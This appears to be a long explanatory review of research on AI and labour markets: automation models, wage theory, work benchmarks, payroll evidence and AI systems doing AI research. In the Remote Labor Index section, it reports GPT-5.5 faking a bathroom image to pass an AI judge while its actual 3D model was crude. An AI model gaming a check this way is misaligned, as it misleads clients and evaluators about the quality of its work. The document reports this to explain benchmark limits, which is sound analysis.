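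By the same logic, a job with many tasks could disappear abruptly once AI has learned nearly all of them. One of Imas's readers summed up the model's implication for office workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, similarly found that, across whole economies, partly automating a complex task raises demand for human work in the remaining steps, while fully automating it lowers that demand. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) took Gans and Goldfarb's paper to suggest that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse, but their result about rising pay applies to partial automation.

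Pay also depends on whether machines take over the harder or the easier part of a job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks' work became more specialised, and their wages rose by 39 per cent while their employment fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' work became easier for others to do, and their wages fell by 13 per cent while their employment rose by 175 per cent.

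### Giving AI a step that people do better

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why an employer might give a step to AI even though a person does it better. In their model, a person has to check any work that AI hands over, but if AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one.

Suppose a job has three steps and every check takes ten minutes. AI always gets the first and third steps right, but gets the second right only half the time. A person can do the second step by hand in eight minutes. Judged on its own, the second step should go to the person, because AI would need two attempts on average, which would take 20 minutes to check.

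If the person does the second step, though, the two AI steps need separate checks, and the job takes 10 + 8 + 10 = 28 minutes of the person's time. If AI does all three steps, each run needs one ten-minute check and half the runs succeed, so the job takes an average of 20 minutes of the person's time. Giving AI the second step therefore saves eight minutes on average, even though AI is worse at that step.

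This is also why gradual progress can have sudden effects. Nothing changes as AI's success rate on the second step rises to 35 per cent, but at 36 per cent it becomes quicker to have AI run all three steps together, and the person only has to check the result.

The calculation assumes that checking the final result of a chain takes no longer than checking a single step. That is optimistic when a mistake in the middle of the chain is hard to see in the result.

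Demirer and colleagues found the expected patterns in data on which tasks people use Claude for. AI does neighbouring steps together more often than chance would predict, and it is more likely to do a step than a similar one elsewhere if it also does the steps around it. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because neighbouring steps might have something else in common that suits AI.

Learning on the job can produce a similar jump. According to *Workflows and Automation*, workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at the tasks the machine can't do. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way adds little to output, and automating the rest adds much more.

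### Weak links in a whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the idea of weak links to the American economy. In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, and whichever is cheaper does it. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, so a surplus of one does little to relieve a shortage of another.

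Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all the work a person could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. That would raise output by less than 20 per cent.

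These numbers are very sensitive to σ. Automating that third would raise output by 50 per cent if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple output if σ were 0.75. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which they treat as an upper limit on σ.

They also point to computers' share of income, which fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, even though a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that people have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s on their desks but are not 100 million times more productive.

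This is good evidence that machines run into bottlenecks when they get better at a fixed set of tasks. But AI may spread to new tasks, as earlier machines did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of American businesses' productivity growth since then would not have happened. The estimate is rough, because they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks machines had taken over and when.

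How income is divided depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Suppose people always have to do 5 per cent of tasks, and machines become infinitely productive at the other 95 per cent. By the formula, output rises only 3.6-fold, and then grows only as fast as people get better at their tasks. People also end up with nearly all the income. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes and the owners of the machines end up with nearly all the income.

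Jones and Tonetti simulated AI as a continuation of past automation, and found that these two futures look the same for about 75 years. They also simulated an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. In that economy, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and the explosion comes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

### Not knowing where the system fails

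An employer may also struggle to tell which tasks an AI system can do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies users who know how good a system is on average but not at their particular task.

He compares the system to a bridge. The pylons are questions the system can answer correctly, and it has to fill in the answers between them from the nearest pylons. Longer spans are more dangerous. If the bridge alternates between spans of two and eight metres, the average span is five metres. But someone crossing it spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate an average of six metres should therefore stay off the bridge, even though its average span is only five.

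Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to one and four metres, but the long spans still make up 80 per cent of the distance the user travels. In Gans's model, making a system larger reduces its errors but does not make it less uneven.

A user who could see the pylons would rely on the system only for tasks close to them, and could benefit even from a system too unreliable to use blindly. Experts who know where AI fails can therefore be very valuable, but this knowledge becomes less valuable as the system improves. With spans of one and four metres, the experienced average is 3.4 metres, so the user who can tolerate six metres no longer needs to know where the pylons are.

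Econlib concluded from the model that AI "will not spell the end of human jobs". The model doesn't support this, because a system can stay just as uneven while even its worst errors become too small to matter. Experts would keep this role longest where mistakes are very damaging or hard to detect.

Gans also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. Developers have good reason to put more pylons where most people walk, and if they do, users would meet fewer long spans than Gans calculates.

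### Worse at everything and still employed

People can keep some work even if AI is better at every task. The reason is comparative advantage, the principle that who should do a task depends on what each worker would have to give up to do it. Suppose an AI agent and a person can each do two kinds of work:

| | Analyses per hour | Interviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 60 | 6 |
| Person | 2 | 3 |

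A company has one hour of a person's time and one hour of an AI agent's time, and it needs three interviews and as many analyses as possible. If the agent does everything, it spends half an hour on the interviews and completes 30 analyses. If the person does the interviews, the agent completes 60. The person's hour therefore adds 30 analyses, although the person could have completed only two in that time.

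This works because the company has only one agent. If it can rent another for $20 an hour, that agent can do the three interviews in half an hour for $10, so the company will not pay the person more than $10 an hour. The cost of the computing that could do the same work caps the person's wage.

The cap falls as AI gets cheaper. If the cost of interviews fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye estimated for benchmark scores, the cap would be 77 cents an hour after one year. Comparative advantage means there is useful work for a person to do, but it doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on.

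### Wages when AI can do all essential work

Whether 77 cents is a disaster depends on what it buys. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with enough computing power. In this economy, computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must increase for the economy to keep growing. People value supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, but the economy can grow without more of it.

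Restrepo explains that the economy can keep growing only if it uses computing for every kind of bottleneck work, with or without people working alongside it. The amount of work people can do is roughly fixed, so any bottleneck work left entirely to them would hold back the growth of everything else. Comparative advantage might seem to suggest that AI would take over some of the bottleneck work and leave the rest to people, but that division could not last.

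If all work is bottleneck work, output then follows a simple formula:

output = A × (Q + C)

Q is the computing available, C is the computing needed to replicate everything people do, and A is the output per unit of computing. People and computers are now perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of what each produces.

Suppose A is 1 and C is 100. When Q is also 100, output is 200 and people earn 100, or half of it. When Q has grown to 9,900, output is 10,000 and people still earn 100, which is now 1 per cent. As Q grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero, while the wage settles at the value of the computing that each worker saves.

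Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside the zone. In the 77-cent example, the lower wage buys as much as before if everything the person buys also becomes 13 times cheaper.

Restrepo acknowledges an important weakness in that argument. Workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. If rents stay high while wages fall, workers can end up poorer. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of such resources.

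The guarantee covers only workers as a whole, so individuals can still lose a lot. How suddenly they lose it depends on what limits AI. If computing is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful but developers are still working out how to automate each task, pay can jump for people whose skills are still scarce, then drop as soon as AI can do the last of their tasks.

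Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently. Fortune (2026) summed this up by writing that most work is not important enough to replace. This would give people only modest security, because the cost of computing caps these wages too. If wages rose above that cost, automating the work would become worthwhile.

Restrepo suggests how low labour's share could fall by comparing the computing power of human brains with estimates of what machines could eventually reach. But the brain's computing power is a poor guide to the wage cap. A calculator multiplies with a tiny fraction of it, and AI might also do much of an expert's work with far less than a brain uses, which would lower the cap.

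Wages for physical work could have a much higher cap. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as moving around and handling objects, can take machines enormous amounts of computing. If essential physical tasks require enough computing, people could keep doing them for a long time, and labour would keep a significant share of income. In that case, a plumber's wage might hold up better than a mathematician's.

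### Will the bottlenecks last?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to bottlenecks, which economists tend to see as a serious constraint. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix. Computers do this standard calculation very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that large gains will come only once AI has removed the vast majority of such bottlenecks. Until then, people who can do the bottleneck tasks remain scarce and valuable.

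Others reply that scarcity makes a task worth automating. In the CES example, the wage rose 2.7-fold, and so did the saving from a machine that could do the same work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the extra pay for work that nobody can measure "precarious", because AI could take over the work once somebody finds a way to measure it. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, with growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

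*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this side with a formal model in which machines improve as they gather data. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, more capital goes to the tasks with the least data, and the economy eventually becomes fully automated. But the model assumes that machines can improve without limit at every task, which is the point in dispute. Jones and Tonetti's scenario with a permanent 5 per cent assumes the opposite. Only evidence about particular tasks can show which assumption is right.

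The evidence from mathematics favours the second side. In March 2026, Tao saw depth as the part of mathematics that needed people, and by November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematics has unusually good ways of checking work, and AI developers had worked hard on it. Other bottlenecks may be harder to find, let alone remove. Willison (2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan as saying that he knew of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, although the number of radiologists was growing. Narayanan suggested that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

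People can also keep a bottleneck on purpose. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) considers "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even if AI could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible. If these jobs employed only a few people, other workers would benefit little.

Following particular bottleneck tasks over time would be more informative than following the pay of people who work with AI, because both sides expect that pay to rise at first. In the same paper, wages rise in the early stages of automation and fall in the later ones. If people still do the same bottleneck tasks after several generations of AI, despite high wages and serious attempts at automation, that would favour Jones's side. So would computing's share of income staying low while AI use spreads.

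The case that AI can replace people would be stronger if each new bottleneck were shorter than the last, and if pay for the people working on it rose and then fell sharply. It would be stronger still if this also happened in work that has no easy, reliable way to check results, because mathematics could then no longer be treated as a special case.

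## What paid work shows about replacement

Most paid work has nothing like Lean to check it. A client can reject a logo or a floor plan for reasons that no program tests. Researchers have therefore given AI systems jobs that people had already done for money and asked whether the results were good enough to sell. Economists have also searched payroll records for signs that employers need fewer people.

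### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include 3D models, animated advertisements, architectural plans and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

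An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

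In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the agents' work and missing parts in 36 per cent. In one typical failure, an agent produced an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos and interactive charts.

In OpenAI's GDPval test, released at about the same time, models matched or beat professionals on nearly half the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval covers kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. Both results can be right, which is a good reason not to read either as the share of work that AI can do.

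The best published result on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In June, Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) quoted Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index at Scale AI, as saying, "I wouldn’t expect to see a rapid jump", but scores jumped within weeks. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached about 21 per cent. Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many projects as either, so the top figure currently depends on a single model.

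Better testing may explain part of July's increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. A company could do the same, so the results are realistic, but older models might also have done better with this help.

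The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. After it was tuned on older models, the judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent, so at most about a third of the work it accepted was good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software, which is the kind of work that is hard for agents.

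Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer, so an employer can't safely assume that AI will be able to do short jobs first. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

### When an attempt is worth paying for

Human evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge each project. Suppose a client pays $50 an hour for this and the agent spends its full $150 budget, so that one attempt and its review cost $159.50. The client tries AI first and hires a freelancer for $633 if it fails:

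average cost = $159.50 + (1 − p) × $633

At July's success rate of 15.8 per cent, trying AI first costs an average of $692, more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At November's 41.3 per cent, it costs $531. Trying AI first saves money once the success rate passes about 25 per cent, but the median project costs only $200, and for that the rate would have to pass 80 per cent.

This probably makes AI look better than it is. The evaluators could compare the agent's work with the professional's finished work, which a real client would not have. Agents may also succeed more often on cheap projects, where replacing the professional saves less. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in 2025, but these accounted for only 1.2 per cent of the total price.

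### One task in four

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from 55 fields. The University of California, Berkeley led the work, and more than 250 professionals contributed, many with projects that had taken them days or weeks. A program had to be able to check the answer to almost every task. This rule would exclude designing a game with monsters, because a program can't check whether the game is good, but allow reproducing an existing game, which a program can compare with the original.

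An agent passes a task only if it gets full marks. In the June 2026 results, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 24.0 per cent of the public tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported 26.2 per cent in July. Codex passed 38.1 per cent of the easiest group of tasks but none of the 38 hardest, and no other agent passed more than one of the hardest tasks.

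With partial credit, Codex scored an average of 64.7 per cent on the easiest group. It often did much of a job without finishing it. This could save time for a professional who knows how to do the rest, but a customer who doesn't would still need to hire someone.

Sun and colleagues examined the failures of another agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7. In about three quarters of them, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a quick script instead of using the specialised software a professional would have used. This is some evidence that they lacked an expert's working knowledge, which more attempts by the same model would not necessarily supply.

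Newer models fail fewer of the tasks. *Agents' Last Exam*, published by Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the benchmark, shows Opus 5.5 passing 38.2 per cent of a nearly identical set. On a revised set of 122 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9 per cent. The "one in four" figure was therefore out of date within months, although the best agent still fails more than half the tasks.

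### Twelve accountants

Both of these tests compare AI's work with work that professionals had finished earlier, under ordinary conditions. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) instead compared AI with people who did the same tasks for the test. Barton's employer, Mercor, hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, to do four simplified month-end accounting tasks. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and fill in a table.

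The accountants scored about 37 per cent on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent in each of its 20 attempts and always took less than ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Each requirement the model met cost $0.21, compared with $10.35 for the accountants.

This is strong evidence that AI is better at searching files and following detailed instructions, but weaker evidence about accounting as a job. Mercor had designed the tasks to defeat AI models, so they contained hidden traps, and one missed number could ruin a score. The accountants worked with an unfamiliar company's files and had no colleagues to ask. Their normal accuracy can't be 37 per cent, because no firm would keep accountants who got most of their monthly figures wrong. Barton writes that the results do not mean accountants are replaceable, and that the test left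 out skills such as talking to clients and asking the right questions.

Mercor also has a commercial interest in the article's claim that good benchmarks now need many experts working together for tens of hours, because it sells AI developers access to experts and data.

Surge AI, another data company, got a very different result with *DAYJOB*, which contains 50 professional tax assignments in which the agent also has to notice issues the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met the 95 per cent pass mark in only 10.8 per cent of its attempts. Accountants might also struggle to reach 95 per cent, but the difference between the two tests fits Barton's explanation that AI does best when somebody has already specified exactly what to look for.

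### From tasks to jobs

The Remote Labor Index, on which Fable 5.2 has an automation rate of 41.3 per cent, leaves out work that requires dealing with a client, working in a team or being somewhere in person. The rate therefore doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 could replace 41.3 per cent of freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues warn that even an agent with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the excluded work.

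Suppose the ten designers at a studio spend 60 per cent of their time on self-contained projects and the rest with clients. If AI completes 41.3 per cent of those projects, and the ones it completes take an average amount of time, it saves about a quarter of the designers' hours (0.6 × 0.413). Checking all the AI's work, including its failures, takes up some of those hours. The studio might then employ eight designers instead of ten, or keep all ten and take on more projects, depending on demand and on which bottleneck tasks remain.

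An automation rate can also understate the effect on jobs. Sehwag said an agent's help might cut a 30-minute task to ten minutes, even though a person still has to review the result. If every project sped up this much, the studio could produce the same amount in a third of the hours, even with an automation rate of zero.

Mazeika and colleagues also question the common reassurance that displaced workers can learn something new. People whose calculating jobs went to machines could move to other work because a calculator could only calculate, but an AI with general skills might learn the new work too. This argument is serious and doesn't depend on AI thinking like a person. But it describes a possible future, since today's agents still fail at most of the existing projects in the index.

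### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, an American payroll company, to look for effects on employment. They followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models might affect.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. It rose by 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same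 rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The 19 per cent gap for young workers in exposed jobs arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they let more of them go. The gap may also count some people twice. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed one, but still has a job.

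There are good reasons to suspect that AI contributed to the declines. They were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap also grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computer occupations.

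They call their results descriptive rather than causal, and they also found reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data.

Many of the jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, so the data may not reliably separate the effects of AI and remote work. Human Resources Director's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study of hiring by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a similar fall in the junior share of new hires when considered separately, but the effect of AI largely disappeared when both were considered together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after controlling for remote work, though they measured total employment rather than the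 junior share of hires.

Agents doing whole jobs can hardly have caused most of the gap. It had already reached 15 per cent in July 2025, three months before researchers reported that the best agent could complete only 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI may still have contributed by helping senior staff do tasks they used to give to juniors, or employers may have hired less because they expected AI to improve.

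The payroll data also end in June 2026, before the best automation rate rose from 4 to 41 per cent. They cover a period when AI was weaker than people at most freelance work, and can't show how employers will respond to the latest models.

### Firms in France, workers in Canada

Many companies use AI without reorganising much of their work around it. *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, Banque de France, 2026) analyses a survey of some 7,000 firms from early 2026. Two thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly general-purpose tools for support work such as sales and administration. Firms have seen only limited productivity gains so far.

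The firms plan to keep investing in AI, but they do not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If they are right, the productivity effect will be weak, because it works partly through lower prices. These are managers' expectations, though, and competition may force prices down anyway.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, the French Treasury, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest. Adoption can be modest even though two thirds of firms use AI, because a firm can count as a user when its staff only draft emails with a chatbot.

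Mehdi and Frenette (2026) of Statistics Canada studied November 2022 to December 2025 in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*. Employment generally grew whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Some of the differences they found continued older trends. For the more recent differences, they could not separate the effects of AI from those of the post-pandemic recovery, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States.

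Like young Americans in exposed occupations, young Canadians have had trouble finding work. The Canadian research centre CSLS (2026) attributes more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than to people losing or leaving jobs. But employers tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone when the economy is weak, so this pattern isn't specific to AI. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work, which is a more specific warning sign.

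### Customer service

Customer service is one of the easiest jobs for AI to do in volume, because a chatbot can answer thousands of people at once. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, used the ADP data to chart employment among customer service representatives from 2021 to 2026. It says AI disrupted young workers first, while employment among older representatives stayed relatively stable or grew.

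Staff turnover can produce this pattern without any dismissals. Suppose a call centre employs 100 people and 30 leave each year. If chatbots take over a tenth of the work, the manager can hire 20 replacements instead of 30. Everyone who wants to stay keeps their job, but hiring falls by a third, which mainly affects young people if they make up most of the new recruits.

There is little evidence that chatbots have lowered representatives' pay. Across the occupations in their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in employment rather than in base pay. Experienced staff may now spend more of their time on difficult cases that the chatbots pass on. Employment figures can't confirm this because they don't record what people do at work.

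Demand probably protects jobs less here than in many other kinds of work. People don't lose more parcels when answering questions about them gets cheaper, though they may ask for help more often if it is quick. Chatbots can also reduce staffing even if they aren't good. A company may count a query as resolved when the customer has given up, and this false acceptance makes the chatbot look more productive than it is.

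### Software development

AI's output has grown even more in software, where agents can rewrite a half-million-line program in days. Yet Mehdi and Frenette found that employment in Canada's coding-intensive professions grew between November 2022 and December 2025, according to the immigration site redim.ca. Workers aged 30 to 49 gained most of the jobs, while employment among those under 30 stagnated.

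Demand is one plausible reason for the difference from customer service. Most companies have more ideas for software than they can afford to build, so cheaper programming can lead them to build more. But the Canadian figures don't prove that AI raised demand for programmers, because their employment might have grown even faster without it.

The evidence on programmers' pay is particularly weak. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of their study, notes that base pay excludes bonuses and shares. These can make up a large part of a programmer's income, so total pay could change a lot while base pay stays the same.

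The evidence is clearer that some programmers have moved from writing code to directing and checking agents. Sumner did this during the Bun rewrite, and agents at Anthropic spend much of their time waiting for a person to answer. This work favours people who can recognise a bad design or an incomplete test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same division across occupations. Employment fell among young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and grew among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from practice.

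Those experienced programmers learned partly by doing the simple tasks that agents now do. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately, and the resulting shortage of experienced staff may not appear for ten years. Each company also has an incentive to let others do the training, because a programmer it has trained can leave for a competitor. Whether the shortage would matter depends on how well AI can check software by then. If agents still need experienced supervisors, companies will have used AI to replace the beginners who would have become those supervisors.

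## AI systems doing AI research, and what forecasts assume about them

AI companies also want to automate the work of the people who build AI. If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and can speed up the research again. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and forecasts of very rapid progress depend on it.

A company may be able to run millions of copies of an AI that matches an ordinary researcher before it can run one that matches an excellent researcher. The forecasts therefore depend on how many ordinary researchers it takes to do the work of one excellent researcher. If a hundred can do it, large numbers of mediocre AI researchers could start a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If no number is enough, the loop can't start until models improve.

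### What a thousand researchers are worth

In the usual model, the pace of research grows with the number of researchers raised to a power below one:

research pace = q × N^λ

N is the number of researchers, q is how fast each one works compared with an ordinary researcher, and λ is the exponent. The economist Charles Jones used a similar exponent in a 1995 theory of economic growth. With λ = 0.5, having 1,000 times as many researchers raises the pace about 32-fold, because the square root of 1,000 is about 31.6.

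To match one person who works ten times as fast, a company needs 10^(1/λ) ordinary researchers. The answer depends heavily on the power:

| Power (λ) | Pace with 1,000 researchers | Pace with a million researchers | Ordinary researchers needed to match one who is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 times | 63 times | about 2,150 |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times | 100 |
| 0.7 | 126 times | about 15,800 times | 27 |

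The power is below one partly because researchers duplicate one another's work, as the 936 agents did when they crowded around an early leader. Some steps also have to wait for others, which limits any team. And AI research needs chips to run experiments, so a company that hires a thousand times as many researchers without buying more chips can choose its experiments more carefully but can't run a thousand times as many.

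The last of these reasons may be stronger than the formula suggests. In the formula, N^λ has no upper limit, so adding enough researchers could make research arbitrarily fast. But if careful thought is a poor substitute for experiments, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is low, the speed of research has a limit that adding researchers cannot raise.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that if AI made each of a company's researchers seven times faster, the company would rather lose 98 per cent of them than lose the AI. That would leave one researcher in 50. Since seven is about the square root of 50, these figures imply that research output grows with the number of researchers raised to a power of about 0.5.

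Nobody has measured the power well. In the table, a million researchers have 250 times as much effect with a power of 0.7 as with a power of 0.3. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, asked how much a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, would speed up AI progress. They concluded that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve both.

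### Ideas that numbers can't buy

The formula also assumes that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Bostrom's chimpanzee example is the obvious objection. More researchers help only if each has some chance of finding the idea, just as repeated attempts at a problem help only if each attempt could succeed.

Results in mathematics give the objection some support, because a new model solved problems in a single run that earlier models had failed to solve in any of theirs. The formula is probably a fair guide to work the researchers can already do, but a poor guide to ideas beyond their ability.

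Forecasters partly account for this by treating research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, separately from the number of researchers. A company with limited computing power gains a lot from better taste because it wastes less of that power on unhelpful experiments.

### When the loop speeds up

The loop can speed up even when the power λ is low. Suppose a software improvement lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With λ = 0.5, research becomes 1.41 times as fast. If the next improvement of the same size needs 1.3 times as much work, because the easy ideas have gone, it still takes 8 per cent less time than the last one. If it needs 1.6 times as much work, it takes 13 per cent more time, and the loop slows down.

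Forecasters call the first case a software-only singularity, because progress keeps getting faster without more chips. The example assumes the researchers have enough computing power for their experiments. It also counts only the growth in the number of researchers, although each new model should make them more capable too.

### Ten problems with a score

Automated researchers have done best where they had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that did alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents worked on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules).

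The agents proposed training methods and data, then tried to raise several safety scores at once without making the model less capable. They found a fix for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they practised on.

For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. If the model had started at 40 out of 100, the agents would have brought it to 91 and the people to 52.

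The comparison somewhat favored the agents. The human figure is an average for ideas that 28 experienced researchers proposed, whereas the agents could test a method, look at the score and revise it many times. Some of their advantage probably came from extra attempts rather than better ideas. This makes little difference to a company that wants the failure fixed, provided the score measures the failure properly.

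In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on another measured goal, finding a training method that could match the results of training on correct answers. After 800 hours of combined work, they had closed 97 per cent of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

AI has the same advantage in software work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares AI's time horizons on three sets of tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which AI succeeds half the time. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, the horizon is about 20 times longer than on the standard set from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is only a third to a half as long as on METR's set. AI's horizon is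 therefore some 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the companies' everyday ones.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, which required a discovery comparable to one that people had recently made, not just a score. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on AI training chips and no internet access.

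Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, and Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

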